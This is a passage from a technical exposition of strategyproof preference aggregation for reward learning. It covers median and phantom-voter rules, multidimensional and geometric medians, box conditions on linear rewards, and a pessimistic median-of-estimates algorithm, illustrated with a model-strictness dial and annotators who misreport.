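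Reward learning can easily choose the mean. If an annotator with peak p gives setting x a reward of −(x − p)², the average reward across annotators is highest at the mean of their peaks. This reward is linear in the features x and x², so it fits the usual linear model. A method that estimates everyone's rewards and maximises their average will therefore set the dial to the mean.

The median of 2, 5 and 8 is also 5, but it stays at 5 if Ana reports 17. The median is strategyproof for any odd number of annotators. Suppose Ana's peak is above the median. If she reports another setting at or above the median, the median doesn't change. If she reports a setting below it, the median either stays the same or moves down, further from her peak. The same argument, reversed, applies to anyone whose peak is below the median. An annotator whose peak is the median already has their favourite setting.

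Groups can't benefit from colluding either. A group can raise the median only if at least one member whose peak is at or below it reports a higher setting, and that member ends up worse off.

The economist Duncan Black introduced single-peaked preferences in 1948. As *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) recounts, he showed that the median is strategyproof and that it wins a majority vote against every other setting. For example, everyone whose peak is at or below the median prefers it to any higher setting, and they make up more than half the group.

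But the standard pipeline can be manipulated even when preferences are single-peaked. In the earlier burying example, every ranking is single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D, including the false one (B, C, D, A), yet the lie made B win the pooled fit. The median of the peaks is A with or without the lie, because two of the three annotators put A first and the third reports B as their peak in both cases.

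### Moulin's theorem and phantom votes

The median is one member of a larger family of strategyproof rules. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for their peak, and found all the strategyproof ones that treat people alike. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, state the result in a form that, for k annotators, reads:

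*A rule that treats annotators alike is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences if and only if there are k + 1 fixed settings a₀, …, aₖ such that the rule always returns the median of p₁, …, pₖ, a₀, …, aₖ.*

Here p₁ to pₖ are the reported peaks. Moulin called the fixed settings phantom voters because they act like extra ballots that the developer fills in beforehand.

The main idea of the proof is that if Ana's peak is above the outcome, changing her report to 20 can't affect the outcome. If the change lowered the outcome, someone whose true peak was 20 could gain by reporting Ana's peak. If it raised the outcome, someone with Ana's peak could gain by reporting 20, at least if they disliked excessive caution much less than excessive laxity. The same reasoning lets us change the report of anyone whose peak is below the outcome to 0. The rule is then fixed by what it returns when j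 annotators report 20 and the others report 0. There are k + 1 such cases, one for each value of j, and their outcomes are the phantoms. (Annotators whose peak is exactly the outcome need separate treatment.)

With three annotators and phantoms at 7, 7, 20 and 20, the rule returns the annotators' median or 7, whichever is higher. This guarantees a minimum level of caution, but it is inefficient because the rule returns 7 even when all three annotators want the dial at 2.

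An efficient rule must return 0 when everyone wants 0, and 20 when everyone wants 20, so it needs a phantom at each end of the dial. These two phantoms cancel out in the median, which leaves k − 1 phantoms. Jennings and colleagues also prove that every strategyproof rule that can reach every setting is efficient.

A developer can use the remaining phantoms to favour caution. With three annotators there are two phantoms to place.

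| Phantoms | Peaks and phantoms in order | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 0, 2, 5, 8, 20 | 5 |
| 7 and 20 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 20 | 7 |
| 20 and 20 | 2, 5, 8, 20, 20 | 8 |

With phantoms at 7 and 20, the dial goes below 7 only if all three annotators want it there, since three of the five votes must be below 7 and neither phantom is. It goes above 7 if any two annotators want that, because the phantom at 20 supplies the third vote. Ben and Carol both want less than 7, but neither can lower the setting by lying. In a group of 100, placing 33 phantoms at 0 and 66 at 20 selects the 67th lowest peak, so the model becomes more permissive only as far as two thirds of the group want.

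Phantoms can also be spread evenly. For three annotators they would be at about 6.7 and 13.3, and the rule would return 6.7. The mean gave the same result when all three annotators exaggerated, and the two results match for any set of peaks. Jennings and colleagues prove that the evenly spread rule is the only strategyproof rule that divides the dial in proportion to the number of annotators at each end when everyone wants one end or the other. If 30 percent of annotators want 20 and the rest want 0, it returns 6.

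The earlier proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem fails here because one step needs a ranking that isn't single-peaked. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only annotators and there is one phantom, at 7. If Ana reports 12, Ben can get any setting from 7 to 12 but no others. To rule out such partial menus, the proof used a ranking with Ana's favourite first, something off the menu second and something on it third. An example is 12, then 6, then 7. But 7 lies between 6 and 12, so nobody with single-peaked preferences and a peak at 12 can prefer 6 to 7.

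Restricting preferences further makes more rules strategyproof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, assume that people always prefer whichever of two settings is closer to their peak, even if the settings are on opposite sides of it. Strategyproof rules can then skip some settings, which helps if those settings are unavailable. Suppose the model behaves erratically at settings between 4 and 10. The developer could take the median of the reported peaks and, if it falls in that gap, use whichever of 4 and 10 is closer to it. This is strategyproof if everyone's preferences are symmetric. Otherwise, somebody with a peak of 6 who prefers 10 to 4 might gain by reporting a peak of 20.

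### How well the median serves the group

The earlier limit of 1/k on the approximation ratio came from cases in which each annotator's favourite is worthless to the others. On a line, choosing the median can be strategyproof and still maximise total welfare. Suppose each annotator loses one unit of reward for every step between the setting and their peak. If the dial is raised one step above the median, annotators with peaks at or below the median each lose one more unit. They make up more than half the group, and the others gain at most one unit each, so the total loss rises. The same argument applies to lowering the dial.

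The result depends on how the losses grow with distance. Suppose Ana's true peak is 17, while Ben's and Carol's are still 2 and 5.

| Setting | Total distance from the peaks | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (median) | 15 | 153 |
| 8 (mean) | 18 | 126 |

If losses grow with the square of the distance, the mean is best, because squaring gives more weight to Ana's large loss. Jennings and colleagues prove that the welfare-maximising rule is never strategyproof when losses grow as distance raised to any power greater than one. The rule that minimises the largest individual loss is not strategyproof either. Its setting is halfway between the lowest and highest peaks, so the people at those peaks can move it by exaggerating.

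Under squared losses, the median's total loss is at most twice the smallest possible. This is because the total squared distance from any setting x equals the total from the mean plus k × (x − mean)², and the median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. With many annotators, this bound is far better than one might expect from the 1/k limit.

Differences in how much people care are a bigger problem. Suppose the peaks are 2, 5 and 8 again, and Ana loses three units for each step away from her peak while the others lose one. The total loss is then 12 at the median and 9 at Ana's peak. If she loses 100 units per step, the total is 303 at the median and still 9 at her peak. A developer who knew that Ana had three times as much at stake could count her vote three times, and the rule would still be strategyproof. But if the developer inferred the stakes from the annotators' answers,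 the annotators could again gain by exaggerating.

A bias that all annotators share is easier to handle. Suppose they all mind each unnecessary refusal three times as much as each request the model should have refused but didn't. The total loss is then lowest at the setting with a quarter of the peaks below it and three quarters above. Adding phantoms at the two ends of the dial can move the median to that point.

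### Finding a peak from comparisons

Reward learning collects comparisons, and annotators may never state their peaks. But if their preferences are symmetric, each comparison shows which side of the midpoint between the two options the peak is on. For example, someone who prefers 0 over 20 must have a peak below 10. A developer can therefore find the peak by bisection, cutting the range of possible peaks roughly in half with each question.

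Ana's peak is 8. She prefers 0 to 20, so her peak is below 10. She prefers 10 to 0, so it is above 5, and she prefers 10 to 5, so it is above 7.5. She also prefers 7 to 10, so it is below 8.5, and these four answers identify her peak. Conitzer shows that when the developer knows the positions of m options, 2⌈log₂ m⌉ comparisons are enough to recover an annotator's whole ranking.

If preferences aren't symmetric, this method can fail badly. Suppose Ana wants the model to be as strict as possible up to 8 but finds anything above that unacceptable, like the person with the budget. She prefers 0 to 20, so the developer correctly infers that her peak is below 10. But she also prefers 0 to 10, so the developer wrongly infers that her peak is below 5, and later questions can't undo the mistake.

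Conitzer instead asks people to compare neighbouring settings. If someone prefers 11 to 10, single-peakedness alone implies that their peak is at 11 or above. A binary search from the middle of the dial therefore finds the peak among 21 settings in at most five questions, whether or not preferences are symmetric. These questions also suit ordinary preference data. Settings 10 and 11 differ only in whether the model refuses the eleventh request, so the annotator chooses between a refusal and an answer to that request.

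The drawback is that neighbouring settings are hard to tell apart when answers are noisy. If Ana's reward falls by 0.2 units with each step from her peak, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that she will choose 8 over 9 only 55 percent of the time, but will choose 0 over 20 in 69 percent of cases. Comparing distant settings gives clearer answers but requires her preferences to be symmetric around the peak.

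Even with symmetric preferences, errors become more likely as the search narrows. *As you like it* (2018), which studies how to locate a person's ideal point from comparisons, finds that errors are most likely when the two options are equally far from that point. Bisection moves towards such pairs. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes the same difficulty in finding the dose of a substance that kills half of a population, and suggests repeating each question as a simple remedy. For Ana's choice between 8 and 9, it would take about 270 repetitions for the majority of her answers to be right 95 percent of the time. If each step lowered her reward by a full unit, 11 repetitions would be enough.

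Faster methods exist if the error rate doesn't depend on the question. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes one that keeps a probability for each possible answer and always asks about the median of that distribution. Its expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of questions. All these methods assume that errors are independent, but someone who sees the same question 270 times will probably repeat their first answer, so a developer would need to vary the wording or the requests.

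Asking questions in sequence gives annotators no new reason to lie if each annotator's questions depend only on their own earlier answers. Without noise, every pattern of answers is then equivalent to reporting some peak, so the proof for the median applies. With noise, the reported peak is an estimate, and a later section covers medians of estimates.

### Annotators who don't fit the line

Suppose Dan thinks the model should refuse the two riskiest requests and also the eleventh, which reminds him of something that happened to a friend. His favourite setting is 2, and his preferences are single-peaked except that he prefers 11 to 10. But if the search starts by comparing those two settings, it then considers only settings from 11 up and ends at 11. In Conitzer's political version, a very left-wing voter is friends with a candidate just right of centre, and the search wrongly identifies that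 candidate as the voter's favourite.

The median limits the effect of such mistakes. If the developer misplaces five of 101 annotators, the median of the estimated peaks still lies between the 46th and 56th true peaks. The error is therefore small when those peaks are close together.

Conitzer warns that any rule is likely to be manipulable once some preferences aren't single-peaked. With the median of reported peaks, though, only the people with those preferences can gain by lying, because the proof that Ana can't gain assumes only that her own preferences are single-peaked. Suppose Eve's favourite setting is 17, but she would rather have a permissive model than one that refuses an arbitrary handful of requests. If the other two reported peaks are 2 and 8, reporting 17 honestly gives 8, while reporting 0 gives 2, which she prefers.

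Majority voting on pairs of settings is more fragile. Suppose three annotators rank a lax, a middling and a strict setting. The first ranks them lax, middling, strict, and the second ranks them middling, strict, lax. Both rankings are single-peaked. If the third ranks them strict, lax, middling, which is not single-peaked, majorities prefer lax to middling, middling to strict and strict to lax, so there is no overall winner.

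Conitzer suggests that a developer could accept only single-peaked reports, which prevents cycles but forces some people to misstate their views. How much this matters depends on the rule. *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999) shows that the preferences under which a median rule stays strategyproof depend on how the rule distributes power. For instance, if phantoms keep the dial from going below 7, it doesn't matter how people rank the settings below 7.

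### Do real disagreements lie on a line?

There is little direct evidence on how often preferences are single-peaked. Conitzer knew of no study of this among voters, and thought single-peaked preferences were most plausible for numerical choices such as budgets. A limit on response length would be a similar choice for a language model. How readily the model refuses requests seems at first to be another.

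*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Eleven percent mentioned the strictness of its guardrails. Of these, 65 percent wanted guardrails, 23 percent rejected them and 11 percent had mixed views. The reasons people gave fit less neatly than these totals on a single scale from permissive to strict. Some complained that models had wrongly flagged their fiction, and others wanted to be able to override a refusal after a warning. People often distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. Two people could want the same number of refusals but disagree about which requests to refuse.

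The dial in this section assumes that everyone agrees on the order of risk. If one person worries most about privacy and another about misinformation, no single order will suit both. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) asked participants separately whether chatbots should refuse requests involving offensive language, dangerous topics, private information and false information. It found that the way the model responded explained about 22 percent of the variation in participants' ethical judgments, while the user's intent explained almost none. The peak a developer infers may therefore depend on how the model words its refusals.

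How human-like a chatbot should be also looks like a matter of degree, but one scale can't record every view on it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) includes poll statements on this question, with views ranging from never to as much as possible. Some of the statements make the answer depend on whether users know how the chatbot has been designed. Someone might want the chatbot to be very human-like if users know this and not at all human-like if they don't.

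*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the largest relevant study, looks at values more broadly and surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each prompt, participants chose between a balanced response, two responses from opposite ends of a value dimension and a default response from a language model. One dimension ran from traditional to secular values, and another from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. People's average scores clustered around the balanced response, but this doesn't show that their preferences were single-peaked, because participants gave only their first choice. Someone with single-peaked preferences would never rank the balanced response below both extremes, and a developer could check this by also asking for the worst response.

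The same data also count against a single line because, when the researchers plotted the two dimensions together, a substantial share of people in every country fell into each of the four quadrants. Someone's position on tradition therefore doesn't determine their position on self-expression. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) sorts the reasons people prefer one response to another into 21 categories, which suggests that a developer would need many separate settings.

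## Several dimensions: when medians still work

A developer can choose several settings by taking the median of the annotators' favourites for each one separately. This coordinatewise median is strategyproof as long as nobody's favourite value for one setting depends on the values of the others. If people's preferences can violate that condition even slightly, the only strategyproof rules are again dictatorships. Linear rewards meet the condition only if the model can reach every combination of feature levels, which is a demanding requirement for a language model.

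### One dial at a time

Suppose one dial, from 0 to 20, sets how strict the model is about private information, and a second sets how strict it is about misinformation. Ben's favourite setting is (0, 0), Ana's is (6, 2) and Carol's is (2, 6). The median is 2 on both dials, so the model is set to (2, 2).

Preferences are separable if someone ranks the settings of each dial the same way wherever the other dials are set. If Ana's preferences are separable, and single-peaked on each dial, she can't gain by lying. Her report about privacy moves only the privacy dial. As in one dimension, a lie can only move that dial away from her peak or leave it alone, and she dislikes such a move wherever the other dial ends up.

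Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, assumed that people have separable preferences with a single peak, and that the rule picks any point that is everyone's favourite. They proved that such a rule is strategyproof if and only if it sets each dial by its own strategyproof rule, using only people's peaks on that dial. This is roughly because people may care about the dials in any proportion. If Ana's report about misinformation could move the privacy dial, someone in her position who cared a thousand times more about privacy would misreport their view on misinformation to get their way on privacy.

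Border and Jordan assume that the dials have no end points. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, point out that the result also holds for dials with end points, provided every combination of settings is available, so that the feasible combinations form a box. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, reach a similar conclusion for a wider class of preferences, which requires only that people prefer one combination to another if it lies between the other and their peak on every dial.

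Each dial can have its own phantom votes, and some people's votes can count for more. Border and Jordan give the example of a consortium of oil companies in Iran that, from 1954, set its yearly output at the highest level supported by members with at least 70 percent of the shares. But they also show that a strategyproof rule can't blend opinions smoothly, as a mean does. If its result on a dial is a differentiable function of the reported peaks, then on that dial it either follows one person or ignores everybody.

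### When the dials interact

Now suppose Ana also minds the total number of refusals. For every two steps stricter the model gets about misinformation, she wants it one step less strict about privacy. Her favourite point is still (6, 2), but if the misinformation dial is at 0, she wants the privacy dial at 7.

Under a simple rule for two people, Ana sets the privacy dial and Ben sets the misinformation dial. Neither has a reason to lie if their preferences are separable, but Ana's are not separable here. Ben wants (0, 0), so honest reports give (6, 0), and Ana would do better by claiming that her privacy peak is 7. A strategyproof rule would therefore have to give her (7, 0) when she is honest. But then Ben's report about misinformation also moves the privacy dial. If he reports 2 instead of 0, the result is (6, 2). This reduces his loss, measured by squared distance from his favourite, from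 49 to 40, which gives him a reason to lie.

Border and Jordan prove that this problem is general. They consider preferences in which the loss is a quadratic function of the distance from the peak. If the dials can interact even slightly, the only strategyproof rules that respect a shared favourite are dictatorships. Any one person's quadratic preferences are separable if we describe the settings with suitable axes, such as total strictness instead of strictness about privacy, but no single set of axes suits every preference the rule must allow. Border and Jordan left open whether dictatorship returns because people's axes differ or because the developer doesn't know them in advance.

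*Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (Zhou, 1991) extends the negative result to all continuous convex preferences. Preferences are convex if, whenever someone likes two settings at least as much as a third, they also like every setting between those two at least as much as the third. With such preferences, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial once the decision has more than one dimension. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2002) covers rules that use chance. It shows that for strictly convex preferences with a single peak, any such rule that is strategyproof and respects a shared favourite must be a random dictatorship.

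Convexity restricts rankings much more in one dimension than in several. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions for Economies with Pure Public Goods* notes that in one dimension, convex preferences with a favourite point are the same as single-peaked preferences. Of any three points on a line, the middle one can't come last. But if three points form a triangle, such as (0, 0), (20, 0) and (0, 20), someone with convex preferences can rank them in any order, which is what the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires. Separable preferences also allow any ranking of those three points. Separability restricts rankings only when the fourth corner, (20, 20), is also available, because anyone who prefers (0, 0) to (20, 0) must also prefer (0, 20) to (20, 20).

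Linear rewards are only a small part of these convex preferences, so Zhou's theorem doesn't settle the matter for them.

### The choice of axes and the loss of compromises

The coordinatewise median depends on how the developer describes the settings. Suppose the developer asks Ben, Ana and Carol about total strictness and the balance between the two topics, instead of about each topic separately. Their totals are 0, 8 and 8, and their balances (privacy minus misinformation) are 0, 4 and −4. The median total is 8 and the median balance is 0, which gives the settings (4, 4). The original questions gave (2, 2), so the new ones make the model twice as strict even though nobody's preferences have changed.

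If people judge settings by straight-line distance from their peak, their preferences are separable in both descriptions and both methods are strategyproof, so the developer can't use strategyproofness to choose between them. Border and Jordan note that such preferences have no natural axes and also allow strategyproof rules that don't split along any axes. In their example, one person's peak fixes the corner of a wedge, and the result is the other person's favourite point in that wedge.

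The coordinatewise median can also miss compromises that everyone would prefer. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three dials and three people, whose peaks are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three people want 0 on each dial, so the median is (0, 0, 0), and nobody gets the 1 they wanted. The even compromise, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), is closer to all three peaks in straight-line distance, though not by every measure of distance.

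| Result | Straight-line distance from each peak | Squared distance | Sum of distances on each dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

If each person's loss is the sum of their distances on the separate dimensions, the coordinatewise median maximises welfare, because the median minimises the total distance on each dimension. It is inefficient here only if people mind one large distance more than several small ones with the same total.

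The example also shows that groups can gain by colluding, which they can't do in one dimension. If people judge outcomes by straight-line distance and all three report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that point is the result, and all three are better off than if they had reported honestly.

With two dials, straight-line distance and an odd number of annotators, the median is always efficient. More than half of the peaks are at or below the median on the first dial, and more than half are at or below it on the second, so at least one peak is at or below it on both. The same is true for the other three combinations of above and below. The median therefore lies within the polygon formed by the peaks, and any move from a point in that polygon takes the model further from at least one annotator's peak. With two annotators, however, the result can be inefficient even with two dials. Border and Jordan point out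 that if each annotator sets one dial, the result is a corner of the rectangle between their peaks, while the efficient compromises lie on a path from one peak to the other.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance from everyone's peak. On a line it is the ordinary median. In more dimensions it doesn't depend on how the axes are chosen, and it always lies within the shape formed by the peaks. In the example with three dials, it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

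El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the geometric median as a tug of war in which everyone pulls the result towards their peak with the same force, however far away they are, which limits the effect of extreme reports. Even a colluding minority cannot move the result wherever it likes, whereas one person can do this to a mean.

But the direction of a person's pull still depends on their report, and people can gain by changing what they report. Suppose Carol's peak is at (0, 0), Ana's is at (0, 10) and Ben's is extremely far to the right. Three equal forces cancel only if they are 120 degrees apart. Ben always pulls to the right, so the result must lie on the line that rises from Carol's peak at 60 degrees. Ana's report determines how far along that line it is.

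If she is honest, the result is about (2.9, 5), which is 5.8 from her peak. If she reports (0, 15), the result is about (4.3, 7.5), which is only 5 away, so she ends up about 15 percent further from her peak by being honest. Kim and Roush (1984), cited by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, showed that the only continuous strategyproof rules in two dimensions that treat people alike are coordinatewise medians, with or without phantoms.

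The gain from lying can be larger than 15 percent. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that for any factor, there is a case in which being honest leaves someone at least that many times further from their peak than lying would. In these cases the other peaks are almost on a line and the liar's peak is in a very specific place, so they conclude that strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice. A large factor can also be a small gain in absolute terms, because the gain can't be larger than the distance the liar moves the result. In a large group, one person can usually move it very little.

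They also prove a limit for large groups. If the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution in at least five dimensions, then with enough people it is very likely that nobody can lie to reduce their distance from the geometric median by more than a certain factor. This factor depends on how unevenly the reports are spread, which is measured by how sharply the average distance from the reports curves upwards around the geometric median in different directions. If it curves equally in all directions, the incentive to lie disappears as the group grows. If the strongest curvature is four times the weakest, the limit on the factor is between 1.25 and 4.

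The curvature is weakest along the dimensions on which people are most divided, so the guarantee is worst for polarised groups, and worse still if people care most about those dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that a liar does best by moving their report towards the main line of disagreement. If others respond by doing the same, the reports become more polarised, which makes lying more attractive. Stretching some axes before computing the geometric median can counteract this, but the developer would again have to choose axes, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether a suitable stretch always exists and how to find it.

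### Linear rewards on a box

So far, everyone has had a favourite point among the settings. With a linear reward, however, Ana always wants more caution if her weight on it is positive. Her ideal policy therefore lies on the edge of what the model can do, and the shape of that edge matters a great deal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the edge is a box. Under this box condition, the model can set the average level of each feature anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, whatever the levels of the others. The best policy for any weight vector then puts each feature with a positive weight at its maximum and each feature with a negative weight at its minimum, regardless of the sizes of the weights.

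Their method takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature and chooses the best policy for the resulting vector. With an odd number of annotators and no weights of zero, the median weight is positive exactly when most annotators have a positive weight. The method therefore amounts to a majority vote on every feature. Ana gains nothing by reporting a weight of 300 instead of 3. If most people want less caution, she can't change that, and if most want more, she already has what she wants. (This assumes that the developer knows the reported weights exactly. The next section deals with estimates.)

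Wojtowicz and colleagues give a way to check such claims. For a feasible set of any shape, a method is strategyproof if and only if it in effect offers each annotator a menu of policies that depends only on the other annotators' reports, then picks that annotator's favourite from it. With three annotators and a box-shaped feasible set, Ana decides exactly the features on which Ben and Carol disagree. Her best choice on each feature doesn't depend on the other features, so one policy can be every annotator's favourite from their own menu.

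Economists have studied another form of this problem, in which a club votes on which candidates to admit. The club can admit any number of them, and each member values a set of candidates at the sum of their individual values. *Voting by Committees under Constraints* (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 2005) recounts an earlier theorem that every strategyproof deterministic rule able to produce all combinations gives each candidate a list of groups of members whose support is enough for admission. A developer could likewise require a two-thirds majority before the model may swear and a simple majority before it may use humour.

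Voting on each feature separately has a price. In this example, each of three features can range from −1 to 1.

| Annotator | Weights (detail, formality, humour) | Reward at (1, 1, 1) | Reward at (−1, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 1, −3) | −1 | 1 |
| Ben | (1, −3, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Carol | (−3, 1, 1) | −1 | 1 |

Every feature wins by two votes to one, so the method chooses (1, 1, 1), although all three annotators would prefer the opposite. Each annotator wins two votes they hardly care about and loses the one they care about most. Even a random dictatorship does better, with an average reward of −1/3. Majority voting removes the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how much people care, so it chooses badly when a minority on each feature cares far more than the majority.

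### Without a box

The median can be manipulated if raising one feature means lowering another. Suppose one prompt has three responses and each response has its own feature, as in the proof of the 1/k limit. Each weight is then the reward for one response.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Carol | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 |
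| Median, all honest | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Median if Ana reports (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |

If everyone reports honestly, the second response has the higher median and wins, so Ana gets 0.8. If she instead reports that it is worth nothing to her, its median falls to 0.2, the first response wins, and she gets 1.

The average feature levels here are the probabilities of the three responses, so they must add up to 1, which makes the feasible set a triangle. If it were a box, the model could have set both the first and second features to their maximum, and Ana would have had no reason to understate her liking for the second. In a triangle, the winner depends on the sizes of the medians, which people can change by misreporting their preferences.

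Ana's lie happens to raise the group's total reward from 2 to 2.1. If Carol valued the first response at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same lie would still work but would lower the total from 2 to 1.9.

A better way of combining the weights would not solve the problem. As an earlier section explained, Hylland's theorem applies in full to a triangle, so only random dictatorships are strategyproof if a shared favourite must win. But what is possible also depends on the kind of preferences people have. People dividing a fixed budget among several projects also choose from a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Jennings and colleagues report that the welfare-maximising rule is strategyproof there if each person judges a budget by adding up its differences from their ideal budget. Unlike linear rewards, those preferences can peak inside the triangle.

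Many feasible sets have shapes somewhere between a triangle and a box. In *Voting under constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (1997) studied the general problem for finite sets of outcomes. Strategyproof rules must still be based on medians, but they must also meet a condition called the intersection property, which coordinates the votes on different dimensions so that the combined result is always feasible. They found that in most applications this leads to an impossibility theorem. For continuous sets, however, Barberà, Massó and Serizawa show that nearly every shape allows some strategyproof rule that isn't a dictatorship.

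But both papers assume that everyone's ideal point, chosen without regard to the constraint, is feasible. Linear rewards often violate this assumption. Someone who gives positive weights to two features wants both at their maximum, which is infeasible when there is a trade-off between them.

The 2005 paper by Barberà, Massó and Neme drops the assumption that everyone's ideal is feasible and shows by example that someone can then gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose a model can be humorous or formal but not both, and it needs the votes of all three annotators to be either. Ana would like both best, then humour alone, then formality alone, then neither. She can't vote for both, so her honest vote is for humour. If Ben and Carol vote for formality, Ana's honest vote leaves the model with neither feature, which is her last choice. Voting for formality would get her third choice. If everyone's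 ideal were feasible, Ana couldn't have these preferences, and someone whose ideal was humour alone would rather have neither feature than formality.

The same paper shows that a constraint need not affect every feature. The features fall into blocks, where the choice in one block doesn't limit the choices in another, so each block can have its own rule. For instance, suppose a model can state drug doses only if it gives medical advice, but can swear or not in either case. A majority vote can then settle swearing. The other block has three options: no advice, advice without doses, and advice with doses. If annotators' weights can be anything, they may rank these options in any order. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any strategyproof rule that can select each of the three must then be a dictatorship. If nobody ranks advice without doses last, the options can be ordered on a line with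 it in the middle, and choosing the median of the annotators' top choices is strategyproof.

### How plausible is a box for a language model?

Although the box condition concerns averages over all prompts, it requires that the model can combine the extremes of its features in every possible way on each prompt. A policy can respond to each prompt separately, so to reach the highest possible averages of both caution and brevity, it must reach both maxima on every prompt.

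In the first section's example about painkillers, response A scored (0.9, 0.2) on caution and brevity, and response B scored (0.3, 0.8). A box would also have to include a response at (0.3, 0.2), as incautious as B and as long as A, and one at (0.9, 0.8), as cautious as A and as short as B. The first is easy to write, but the second may not exist. If it doesn't, averaging over other prompts can't restore that corner of the box.

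It can make the damage small, however. On prompts where the features form a box, an annotator can't gain by lying about their weights, for the reasons given above. Their overall gain is therefore at most the share of other prompts multiplied by the most they could gain on one of them. If trade-offs affect 2 percent of prompts, the median is close to strategyproof, but the bound is much weaker for features like brevity and detail, which trade off on nearly every prompt.

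For a model that chooses between two options on each query, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the feasible set is a zonotope, a shape formed by adding up line segments. Each query contributes one segment, which points in the direction of the difference in features between its two options. The zonotope is a box only if the two options in every query differ in a single feature. A and B differ in both features, by (0.6, −0.6), so a single query with options like these breaks the condition.

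Sometimes the feasible set is a box along axes other than caution and brevity. If half of the queries have differences of (0.6, −0.6) and the other half have differences of (0.6, 0.6), the feasible set is a square rotated by 45 degrees. Majority votes on "caution plus brevity" and "caution minus brevity" would then be strategyproof, but taking the median weights on caution and brevity might not be. A later section describes a method that uses votes on the queries, which works even if the feasible set is not a box.

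The condition is implausible for features taken from inside a language model. With 4,096 features, the box has more than 10^1200 corners, and every prompt on which all the features can vary would need a response at each corner. The axes are also arbitrary. If a developer rotates the features and everyone's weights in the same way, every reward stays the same, but the coordinatewise median may lead to a different policy.

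A short list of features chosen by people is more promising, especially if the features concern different prompts. Whether a model swears and whether it gives medical advice are nearly independent because they usually come up in different prompts. Features of style, such as length, detail and hedging, tend to appear in the same responses and interfere with each other. A developer with five features could test the condition directly by trying to train a model for each of the 32 corners. With the 21 categories of reasons from the previous section, there would be over two million corners.

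Even with a perfect box, a person can gain by misreporting if training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the policy short of the corners, so the size of the median weight matters again. Suppose a single feature is either −1 or 1, the starting model produces each equally often, and τ is 1. Ben, Ana and Carol have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The median is Ana's 0.5, and the trained model produces the feature 73 percent of the time. If Ana reports 5, the median becomes Carol's 1 and the figure rises to 88 percent, which Ana prefers.

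A developer could prevent this by using only the sign of each median and giving every feature a weight of fixed size. The result would again be a majority vote, and it would be strategyproof as long as changing the weight on one feature didn't affect the levels of the other features.

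## The median of estimated rewards

A majority vote on each feature is strategyproof if the box condition holds and the developer knows everyone's weights. In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates) for this situation. It takes medians of the estimated weights and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with the data.

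The median of estimated rewards comes with two stated guarantees. The first is that annotators can gain only a little by lying if each of them makes many comparisons, though this requires a small change to the method when there are two or more features. The second is that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, which is false without an extra assumption about how people's weights are distributed.

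### The algorithm

The method has four steps.

1. For each annotator i, fit a separate logistic regression to i's answers, which gives the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ᵢ of i's weights.

2. Draw a confidence set Cᵢ around θ̂ᵢ. Let x be the difference in features between the two responses in a pair. The distance between θ and θ̂ᵢ is the root mean square of (θ − θ̂ᵢ) · x over the n pairs that annotator i compared, so two vectors are close if they imply similar answers to those comparisons. Cᵢ contains every vector within a distance of about √((d + log(k/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted chance of error.

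3. Pick one vector from each annotator's set and take the coordinatewise median. The median set contains the results of all possible picks.

4. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable vector in the median set, and return the policy with the highest score:

π̂ = argmax_π min_θ θ · z(π), with θ ranging over the median set.

With a single feature, each confidence set is an interval, and the median set runs from the median of the lower endpoints to the median of the upper endpoints. Suppose the feature is formality, which the model can set anywhere from −1 to 1.

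| | Estimated weight | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | −0.6 | −0.8 to −0.4 |
| Ana | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Carol | 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Median | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |

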